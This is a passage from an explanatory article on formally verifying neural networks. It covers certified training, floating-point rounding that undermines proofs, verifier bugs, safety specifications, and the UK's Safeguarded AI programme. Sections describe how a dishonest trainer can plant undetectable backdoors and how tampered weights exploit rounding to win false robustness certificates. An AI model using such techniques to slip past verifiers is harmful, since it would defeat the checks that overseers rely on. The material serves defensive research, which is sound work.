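The TRADES networks resisted attack best, but the quick method proved none of their answers robust. The same happened with handwritten digits, where 98.4% of images survived the attack and the proof rate was again zero. Most of those networks' answers may well be robust, but the bounds were far too loose to prove it. For the digits, the calculated range of outputs was about 150 times as large with TRADES as with set-based training.

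Branch and bound could probably prove some of these properties, but it takes much longer. Koller and colleagues used the quick method to verify one network on 10,000 digit images in about 30 minutes. They cite earlier work in which slower methods took up to 34 hours.

Putting more weight on the bounds does not always help. In a separate test on digits, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the proved share from 93.5% to 94.0% but reduced ordinary accuracy from 98.7% to 97.6%. At τ = 0.3, the proved share fell to 88.9% and ordinary accuracy to 96.6%.

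None of those four methods is ordinary training. The best evidence for a comparison with ordinary training is a competition benchmark from the developers of CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich. They trained one network design, with seven layers of 250 neurons, on three sets of images by three methods: ordinary training, IBP and set-based training. α,β-CROWN proved 25 of the benchmark's 180 properties, refuted 127 and left 28 unsettled.

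Ladner and colleagues list the result for each property without naming its network, so they give no score for each training method. But α,β-CROWN proved every third property among the first 60, or 20 in all, nearly always in about a second. Of the other 40, it refuted 19 and left 21 unsettled. Its five remaining proofs, all among the last 60 properties, fit the same every-third pattern. The most likely explanation is that the list rotates through the three training methods. If so, the verifier could prove one method's network robust on all 20 of its properties among the first 60, but it proved no properties of the other two networks, which have the same design.

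Training did not rescue every case. All 60 properties in the middle of the list were false.

### The best certified networks

In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. He trained six classifiers with MTL-IBP, which combines the loss under attack with the loss from interval bounds. He ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. TinyImageNet is a harder collection of photographs in 200 categories.

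| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

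In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out. That is only 5%, but those attempts alone used nearly 35 days of computing time.

The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is more robust. The standard network is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of images, and the wide one on between 60.3% and 74.6%, depending on how many of the unsettled properties are true. The wide network looks worse in the table only because the verifier timed out on more of its properties. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming the bottleneck, since better training has little practical value if the guarantees take too much computation to establish.

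Unlike some others, these networks need branch and bound. For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of the properties, including many of the hardest. α,β-CROWN proved 27 and refuted 11. SuperSimple, which never splits into cases, proved none of the 60, although it had proved 21 properties in the CORA benchmark, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN. MTL-IBP lets the trainer choose how much the bounds count in training. Counting them less generally improves accuracy, but the verifier then has to split into more cases.

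### What certified training costs

Certified networks make more mistakes on ordinary images than uncertified ones. Uncertified classifiers have exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for about a decade. The better of Kaulen's networks for changes of 2/255 is about 10 percentage points below that, and for changes of 8/255 the gap is about 37 points. Part of the gap arises because the certified networks are fairly small. Still, this is a large loss of accuracy for a modest guarantee, since a change of 8/255 is only about 3% of the range of each colour value.

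The loss of accuracy also seems to grow with the difficulty of the task. In the experiments by Koller and colleagues, IBP lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on digits compared with TRADES, and by 36 points on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, accuracy fell from 28.1% to 9.6%, and IBP could still prove only 2.9% of images robust. Loose bounds are a likely cause. If the bounds exaggerate how much the output can change, training reduces the network's sensitivity more than robustness requires, including its sensitivity to differences it needs to classify images correctly.

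Whether provable robustness is worth a loss of accuracy depends on the use. A network that always gives the same wrong answer is robust, but it isn't safe. A system that can hand uncertain cases to a person might benefit from a network that is less accurate overall but has proofs for many of its answers.

Ladner and colleagues cite work from 2019 that used certified training with interval bounds to make text classifiers robust to substituted words or symbols. One of the two vision transformers in the competition was also trained with a small interval bound propagation (IBP) term in its loss, so IBP training can be combined with attention.

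A large language model would be much harder to train this way. Calculating interval bounds roughly doubles the computation in a training run, which is a serious burden when training already takes months on thousands of processors. Set-based training needs far more computation because it tracks noise terms whose number can grow with the number of neurons. Interval bounds through dozens of attention layers would also probably be so loose that training the model to tighten them would destroy much of what it had learned. Finally, the developer would have to state the desired behaviour as a formula that the training procedure can bound, which is far easier for "keep the same label" than for "do no harm".

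### Hidden triggers in the weights

A dishonest trainer might build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. For example, the supplier of a spam filter could make it accept any message with a certain pattern of spaces. The filter would work normally in any test that didn't happen to include the pattern.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a backdoor can be undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can tell a model with the backdoor from one without it noticeably better than by guessing. The theorem depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, of the kind that also underlie the digital signatures on software updates and much of the internet's security.

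How much the theorem covers depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only run the model, a dishonest trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. If the tester can also inspect the weights and the training data, the theorem covers only certain methods that learn from random features, which are fixed random calculations on the input. With these methods, the trainer can use the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. This stronger result does not cover transformers trained in the usual way. The theorem also does not imply that the backdoors people plant in practice, for example by adding bad examples to the training data, are equally well hidden.

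The theorem rules out an efficient, general-purpose backdoor detector, which also limits verifiers. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier could usually prove that honest models of the kind the theorem covers keep the same answer after any small change. It could never prove this for a model with a backdoor that a small change triggers, because the claim would be false. A successful proof would therefore show that the model was honest, and a failure would suggest that it was not, so the verifier would be a backdoor detector. Wherever the theorem applies to inspected weights, an efficient, sound verifier must nearly always fail on honest models too, if the specification includes the changes that trigger the backdoor.

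The theorem covers only particular families of models, so proofs about others remain possible. Koller and colleagues' fast method proved that their set-based networks were robust on about 96% of the test digits. For those images, no trigger within the allowed changes can alter the answer, even if the trainer tried to plant one. The theorem also covers only efficient tests, so it does not rule out a complete verifier that may take exponential time.

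An honest trainer can help by supplying a proof with the weights, as in proof-carrying code. The trainer is best able to do this because they can choose a training method that makes a proof possible. Buyers would then have a reason to refuse weights without a proof. But a missing proof would not show that the trainer was dishonest, because proofs about honestly trained networks can also be hard to find.

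A valid proof also doesn't rule out triggers outside its specification. A trainer could use certified training to make a classifier robust to changes of 2/255 in every colour value, then plant a backdoor that responds to a bright yellow square in one corner of the image. The backdoor would work even though all the robustness proofs were correct. For a language model, the trigger could be an ordinary phrase anywhere in the prompt.

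When a backdoor's trigger is small enough, a user could get some protection by running a fast verifier on each input as it arrives. Suppose an attacker triggers the backdoor by changing an image by less than ε. The original image is then within ε of the changed one, and the network gives it a different answer. A sound verifier therefore cannot prove that the answer stays the same for all images within ε of the changed image, so the user can reject that image. This works even if nobody knows that the backdoor exists, but the user would also have to reject every harmless image that the verifier could not prove robust.

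### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), including two of the researchers behind the 2022 theorem, proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their methods only require running the model, so they work even if its weights are secret.

The idea comes from random self-reducibility, a property of some problems that lets a person work out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. Suppose the correct rule is to multiply a number by 3, and a model follows it except that the input 7 triggers a wrong answer. To get the answer for 7 without asking about it, the user picks a random number such as 12 and asks about 19 and 12. The model answers 57 and 36, and the difference, 21, is the right answer for 7. Each question on its own looks random, so the trigger is unlikely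 to appear in either. If the model makes occasional mistakes, the user can repeat this with other random numbers and combine the results.

The guarantee depends on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model, so it holds even if a dishonest trainer designed the model. But the method works only where the correct answers have a suitable structure. The multiplication example needs a rule by which the answers for 19 and 12 determine the answer for 7. Nobody knows a similar rule for combining a chatbot's replies to random prompts into the right reply to a different prompt.

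## Whether a proof holds for the network as it runs on real hardware

Most network verifiers assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round the results of their calculations. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) lists seven verifiers that assume real arithmetic throughout, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum. A proof from one of these tools can be mathematically correct and still not hold for the network that people use. Hatfield-Dodds's objection about floating-point arithmetic would therefore remain even if verifiers could handle networks of any size.

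### Rounding and the order of addition

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of each operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, it can represent only multiples of 8, so the order of a sum can change the answer:

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

10^8 + (−10^8 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the computer rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000, and the 1 disappears.

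A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the weight file does not specify the order in which to add them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, the file format used in the verification competition, does not specify it either. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units and may combine the partial sums in a different order on the next run. The order can also depend on the software library, the chip and the number of inputs in a batch. The resulting differences in the sum are usually tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one a language model picks and therefore the text that follows.

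Rounding can also break an obvious property of a formula. In exact arithmetic, the function x / (|x| + 1) never falls as x rises. Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

### Verified networks that fail

Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to show that a network verified as robust can fail because of rounding errors, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They then ran the networks with five implementations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For each implementation, they found pairs of images that contradicted the verifier's result. The network had been verified as robust around the first image,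 and the second was within the allowed change, but the running network gave the two images different labels.

Jia and Rinard had to search for these pairs close to the point where robustness fails, so the pairs do not show how often rounding matters in practice. Murray tested this on three image classifiers. With ordinary trained weights, Murray's search found false certificates only for changes to the image between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, which are far too small to matter. For changes of the usual size, it could not refute the certificate of any test image.

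The results were worse when somebody had tampered with the weights. The same search refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates for the three classifiers, or up to 7.9% of those issued, although each classifier had lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

The tool that issued these certificates calculated with exact fractions and was formally verified, but only on the assumption that the network also used exact arithmetic.

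### Sound in theory and sound in practice

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that "sound" covers two different guarantees. A verifier is theoretically sound if the bounds it computes always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if those bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce, whatever the precision, hardware, software and order of operations.

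Suppose a verifier applies interval arithmetic to the sum above, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If it adds 10^8, −10^8 and 1 from left to right, no rounding occurs and both limits are 1. This is correct for exact arithmetic, but hardware that adds 1 to one of the large numbers first outputs 0. If the verifier also uses that order, its limits are 0 and 8, which cover both results. Szász and colleagues prove that, in any environment that allows every order of addition, interval arithmetic can produce limits that exclude the hardware's output. Methods based on zonotopes or on CROWN's linear bounds have the same weakness.

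Researchers tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They altered a digit classifier so that its answers depended on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. The altered networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. In one case, the only difference between the environments was whether a graphics processor processed the images one at a time or in batches of ten.

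All eight verifiers missed the bad behaviour that depended on precision. Of the three networks whose behaviour depended on order, one misled all eight verifiers, one misled four and one misled none. Szász and colleagues attribute the other four verifiers' success on the second network to luck, since none of the methods guarantees it. The network that misled all eight never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, so it shows a gap in the guarantee rather than an observed failure.

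Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness requires much more computation. If the order of additions can vary, a verifier that uses interval arithmetic has to find an order that gives the smallest or largest possible result. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, even if a + b and b + a count as the same, and sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find the extremes. They conjecture that the problem is NP-hard, because a very similar one is.

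This argument is weaker than it looks because a verifier does not need the exact extremes. Limits somewhat beyond them are still sound and can take very little computation.

### Bounds that cover every order

Murray uses a standard result from numerical analysis. If a computer adds up n products in any order, its result differs from the exact sum by at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) × (sum of the sizes of the products)

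Here u is the largest relative error in one operation, which is 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic. A tiny extra term covers numbers very close to zero. For the sum of 10^8, −10^8 and 1, the formula allows an error of about 36, which is loose but covers both possible computed results, 0 and 1. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, the error is at most 0.02% of the sum of the products' absolute values.

The method carries this error through the network. Each layer can magnify the error it receives, roughly by the most that the layer can stretch any input, and then adds rounding errors of its own. The result is a limit on how far rounding can change the predicted label's lead over a rival. The label is robust if, for every rival,

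lead − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

L limits how fast the lead can change in exact arithmetic, and ε is the allowed change to the input. E₁ and E₂ are the limits on rounding error for the original and changed inputs. For example, if the lead is 2, L is 5, ε is 0.3 and each rounding limit is 0.1, the remaining lead is 2 − (5 × 0.3) − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the proof succeeds. The tool must also check that no number can become too large for the format.

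The table shows the share of test inputs that the method proved robust for six classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measurements to tighten the limits on rounding error.

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
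| Clothing images | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

Each proof took a few milliseconds on a laptop. The particle physics network has five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 4.2 million weights, and the test covered 500,000 inputs. So for networks of this size, allowing for every order of addition takes little computation and usually causes few proofs to fail. The photographs are the exception because their inputs are large compared with the change the proof allows, which makes the rounding errors relatively large too.

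Older tools that account for rounding have achieved less. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, proved almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers when it used its own 32-bit analysis. Murray counts DeepPoly among the verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues misled it too. Published results for another tool, FMIPVerify, cover only networks about a tenth the size of Murray's, on images of 7 by 7 pixels.

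Language models usually calculate with 16 bits or fewer, and at that precision Murray's method proved nothing for any network. In the 16-bit format Murray tested, u is 2^−11, so for 3,072 inputs the possible error is more than three times the total size of the products. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, and Murray suggests that modelling this could make the error limits useful again. The theory would also have to cover softmax and the other transformer operations that introduce their own rounding.

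### Integers, fixed environments and proofs about code

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no total is too large for the format. Quantised networks store their weights as small integers, and some also calculate with integers. If weights and inputs lie between −127 and 127, a sum of 4,096 products is at most about 66 million, which fits easily into a 32-bit integer. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks for this reason. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as integers with a fixed scale, but they did not test it.

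QNNVerifier, a tool for quantised networks, translates them into C and passes the code to verifiers for ordinary programs. Murray reports that such verifiers are still limited to small networks. Many quantised language models also use integers only for storage and convert them to floating-point numbers before calculating, which brings back the rounding problem.

Another option is to hold the computing environment constant. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are practically sound if the network always uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of operations, and the verifier follows them exactly. They suggest this for future tools but have not built one. The proof would cover only that environment, so a new chip, an updated library or a different batch size could invalidate it. A company that runs a model on its own servers might accept these conditions and some loss of speed,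 but a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control where other people run them. BEAVER's proofs have a similar limitation, because they add up probabilities that the network calculated on a particular machine.

The most direct approach is to verify the C program that runs the network, since its code specifies the order of the operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight automatic software verifiers on 912 tasks, which ranged from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

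For networks with a single input, the team could find the right answer by running each network on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3, about 2.1 billion numbers in all. Two such inputs would have more than 10^18 combinations.

The team also translated some networks from earlier verification competitions into C. For two of the 208 properties that network verifiers had refuted, none of the known counterexamples worked in the C version. Nobody had tampered with these networks, so the implementation can matter for ordinary networks too.

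### Mistakes in the verifiers

A method that is sound on paper can still give false proofs if the program that implements it has a bug. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou appeared to prove every property in the vision-transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an outside solver that Marabou used. Marabou's case is another reason for caution about ACT's unmatched 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026.

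The organisers of the competition usually do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. Rounding affects this check, and in earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance. Suppose a property requires an output to stay below 1, and the largest possible output is 0.99995. One tool could prove the property while another submitted the input that gives 0.99995, and both answers could count as correct.

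Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the specified set, and the organisers run the network on it using a fixed version of the ONNX software on an ordinary processor. If the output breaks the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. The organisers admit that borderline cases may still depend on how the software rounds.

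Their table of incorrect results also includes cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply one. The table lists 955 results for an early prototype called Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five tools, including the AI-written vibecheck, had none. α,β-CROWN's one error among more than 3,000 answers is a good record. But unless the organisers know the right answer, they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and there may be no tool that can find one for the hardest properties.

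Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on problems with known answers. They trained 26 networks that contain 206 counterexamples that the usual attacks fail to find. A verifier must have a bug if it reports a proof of a property that one of these counterexamples violates. The tests exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The original benchmark also contains ordinary properties, so developers can't assume every property is false. In the 2025 competition's version, however, Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid mistakes by never reporting a proof. The competition's 100 networks built from logical formulas are better balanced, since 50 of the formulas have a solution and 50 do not. Benchmarks like these can reveal bugs, but a verifier that passes them may still have some.

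### Proofs that a simpler program can check

If a verifier wrote down its proof, a separate program could check it, and users would not have to trust the verifier or the way it found the proof. For the two-neuron network that computes |x|, the verifier could supply the two upper lines from linear relaxation, 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5. The checker would only have to confirm that each line is at least as high as its ReLU at x = −1 and x = 1, then add the lines to get the limit of 1.

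With branch and bound, the proof would also have to list the cases, and the checker would confirm that none is missing. Such proofs can be very long, since a verifier may need hundreds of thousands of cases for a single property.

Ladner and colleagues cite work from 2022, 2025 and 2026 on generating such proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that the 2022 method works only with a particular verifier, so it cannot test the many others developed independently.

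Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean use a small trusted checker to check every finished proof. Users of most network verifiers have to trust the whole verifier, the libraries that run it on a graphics processor, and sometimes a commercial solver. A similar checker for network verifiers would mean trusting much less software, but a checked proof about real numbers would still not account for rounding in the deployed network.

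Murray has taken some steps towards combining the two. Murray used Rocq to check the theory of rounding errors, assuming a few standard facts about matrices. The machine-checked version covers only addition from left to right, though the written theory covers any order. The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python and is not formally verified. Murray tested its exact-arithmetic part against the older verified tool, but leaves generating a verified program from the Rocq proofs to future work.

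The older tool uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own, but this is slow. One preparatory step for the CIFAR-10 classifier took tens of hours. Murray's program does the same step in 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven limit on the rounding error.

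## Whether safety can be written down precisely enough to prove

Even a verifier that could handle any network and account for every rounding error would need a specification to check the network against. "Be safe" is too vague to serve as one because it leaves open which inputs count and what must be true of the outputs. Someone has to translate it into a precise specification, and the translation can lose much of what people meant.

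### From an output range to deception

Consider a network that steers a small vehicle and must never output an angle of more than 30 degrees either way. With f as the network, the specification is

for every sensor reading x in the stated range, −30 ≤ f(x) ≤ 30

This statement is fully specified, because anyone with the weights and the rules of arithmetic can tell exactly what would violate it. It isn't meant to guarantee that the vehicle stays on the road.

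Local robustness is just as precise, but its limit ε on pixel changes is a crude substitute for what people want, which is for pictures that look alike to get the same label. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many colour values by far more than ε, though few viewers would notice.

BEAVER's privacy oracle uses an even cruder substitute for privacy, the rule that a response must not contain any email address on a given list. This rule is fully specified and a computer can check it with certainty, but it captures only a small part of privacy. A response would pass if it spelled out an address in words or revealed where somebody lives.

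The requirement that a model must not help anyone do serious harm cannot be stated completely in formal terms. The same paragraph about drug doses can help a nurse or a poisoner. Whether it does harm depends on what the reader already knows and does next, and neither is part of the network's input or output.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, discuss a similar rule against chatbots ever giving harmful advice. A robust version would need a very detailed model of the world, because the effects of advice depend on so many facts. They also consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network, which is difficult when nobody understands its inner workings. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, so even perfect knowledge of the consequences would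 not settle every case.

Deception is even harder to specify, because a false sentence may be an honest mistake and a true one may be chosen to mislead. Even a complete set of facts about the outside world would not be enough to identify it. A verifier would also need information about what the network represents as true and why it produced that sentence. Tegmark and Omohundro say that people who want an AI that never lies must impose that requirement and run only versions that provably obey it, but they do not say how to write the requirement down. They advise starting with easier specifications, such as one for computer logins, before worrying about "don't drive humanity extinct".

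The specification can always be made precise by using a particular classifier to define harm. For example, it could require the response to get a harm score below 0.5, much as BEAVER used a classifier for toxicity. A verifier can work with that requirement, but the theorem is then about the classifier's scores rather than harm itself.

Suppose the classifier wrongly passes one harmful response in 1,000. That may be tolerable when nobody has selected the responses for their ability to pass. But a search through 10,000 harmful responses would find about ten that pass, and training a model to satisfy the classifier can amount to such a search. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this as a reason that specifications for capable systems may need to be very accurate. The problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target.

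"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context and which nobody has come close to reaching. The list of email addresses is at about level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. A logical formula that relies on a neural network to recognise a human concept is at level 4.

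Sometimes the behaviour of a whole system is easier to specify than that of its parts. Nobody can define "pedestrian" as a formula over the pixels of a camera image, so the network that recognises pedestrians has no complete specification. But engineers can specify that "the car stays at least one metre from every person", because that is a statement about positions. This requirement describes the whole car's behaviour rather than the network's, so to prove it they need a model of the road, the car's brakes and how people move.

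### A box of numbers and the meaning of a sentence

The safeNLP benchmark shows how much of a safety requirement can be lost when it is written formally, even for a narrow task. One of its two small networks has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), who describe the research behind this kind of benchmark in *NLP Verification*, chose the task partly because of proposed laws that would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. In theory, a compliant system must recognise the question however the user words it.

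The specification uses geometry because a verifier can't work with "every way of asking this question". The separate language model, called an embedding model, turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point in 30-dimensional space. The ranges that the verifier checks form a box around the points for one sentence and its rewordings.

A successful proof covers infinitely many points in a box, but only a tiny fraction of them correspond to any sentence. Users can type only words, and the embedding model maps each text to a single point. The model can't be run backwards from an arbitrary point to a sentence, so people can't inspect the box to find out what it contains. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between regions of the space and the meanings of sentences.

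Boxes also include a lot of unintended space. Suppose one wording of a question lies at (0, 0) and another at (1, 1). The smallest upright box around them also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), where there may be no sentence or one with a different meaning. In 30 dimensions, a box with two wordings at opposite corners has more than a billion other corners. The tightest convex shape around the points, their convex hull, would exclude most of this extra space, but finding it in so many dimensions takes too much computation. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the box to fit the points more closely. In the two-dimensional example, a box turned by 45 degrees could shrink to the line between the two wordings.

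The simplest regions are small cubes or balls of a fixed size around each known sentence. Shrinking them makes the network's answer easier to verify, but fewer new sentences fall inside, and a proof about a region that contains only the known sentence is of little use. In the team's experiments, regions built from rewordings were easier to verify and contained more new sentences, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Training the network to resist attacks inside those regions also made it easier to verify.

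The opposite error is a region that contains a sentence with the wrong meaning. In one example, the team asked Vicuna, a language model, to reword "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The second sentence does not ask whether the chatbot is human. If its point lies in a verified region, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

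No verifier can detect this, because it treats both sentences only as points. The team estimates how well a region matches a meaning by generating more rewordings and counting how many fall inside. It also counts how often sentences of the wrong class fall inside, and checks the rewordings with human judges and automatic measures of similarity. These tests are sensible, but the next user may write something nobody tried. The proof therefore covers the link from the region to the label, but the link from words to the region is supported only by testing.

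A perfect recogniser would also meet only part of what the law requires, because the chatbot still has to answer honestly after the small network has recognised the question.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to state and prove properties that go beyond a network's outputs. They call it guaranteed safe AI. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's 17 authors, and so is Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. The framework has three parts:

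- The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen as a result of each output of the AI system.
- The safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

A specification can refer to outcomes only with a world model. A rule against hitting pedestrians therefore needs one, but a limit on steering angle doesn't, because whether the limit holds doesn't depend on what the world is like.

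The certificate can be about the AI's output instead of its weights, so the framework can be applied to networks that nobody understands, without examining their weights. Suppose a neural network of any size plans how to use a battery that holds 50 units of energy and must never fall below 10. It proposes to draw 5 units an hour for six hours. According to the world model, the real draw may differ from the plan by up to 10%, so the total lies between 27 and 33 units and at least 17 remain. The verifier approves the plan. Eight hours at the same rate could use 44 units and leave only 6, so the verifier rejects that plan.

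In this arrangement the network never acts directly. Every output has to pass the verifier first, and a simple backup controller can take over when nothing passes. A hidden trigger in the weights could make the network propose a terrible plan, but not one that breaks the specification and still gets through. (It could still propose the worst plan that is allowed.)

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that specifying safety precisely may be much easier than understanding the network. They compare it to chess, where the rules are far simpler than any strategy for playing well. A short program can confirm that a grandmaster's move is legal without any analysis of why the move is good. They say it is an empirical question whether the same is true of a given practical task.

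The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan is safe for n steps, then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If each step has an independent one in 1,000 chance of error, the chance of no errors is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. So it helps to approve actions for a short time and then check again. The framework also calls for monitoring, so that the system can switch to its backup when events stop matching the model.

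People are the hardest thing to model. The paper concedes that an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may not be possible, and suggests listing a set of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This works well for a robot arm that must stop wherever a worker steps, but badly for a chatbot. Somebody could misuse almost any useful answer, so if the model allows readers to do anything with an answer, the verifier would have to reject nearly everything.

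The paper's definition of "guaranteed" also covers more than proof. It accepts estimates that would become correct only with unlimited computation, although the paper says strong guarantees need at least a known limit on what the verifier has not yet covered.

### Where the UK's Safeguarded AI programme stands

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple started the programme, which has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027 and has changed a great deal since it began.

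The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. One part of the programme would develop machine-learning systems for this approach, and another would apply it to real industries. Nine teams received funding for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the two Oxford projects concerns electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that learn to balance the power grid together. The other uses probabilistic models to check AI systems that manage business processes.

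ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon be developed anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis from May 2026, the programme's current director, Ammann, writes that the £18 million intended for machine learning has gone to software tools with which large numbers of AI agents can build models and proofs, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, though the existing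 projects continue. In a call that closed on 1 July 2026, it sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems rely on.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the world. The thesis still lists power grids, medical devices and climate models as later targets. But the programme has moved first to the area where specifications are easiest to write. A firewall is software, and its rules about which messages may pass are already formal.

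Ammann acknowledges that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check. AI can help by finding unusual cases and hidden assumptions. But writing a specification also means deciding questions such as how much risk is acceptable, and the programme has funded work on whose preferences should count. Someone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them, and Ammann treats this as an open problem.

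### Can a model of the world be good enough?

Sceptics object that a proof applies to a system of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology offer no complete set of rules that anyone could use to predict an AI system's effects. Even with such rules, they argue, a prover would need data about the starting state of everything that matters, including people's bodies and minds. They point out that engineers don't have such proofs for today's drones and cars. A verified kernel in a helicopter, for example, can stop an attacker from taking over the flight computer, but its proof doesn't cover how weather affects the helicopter.

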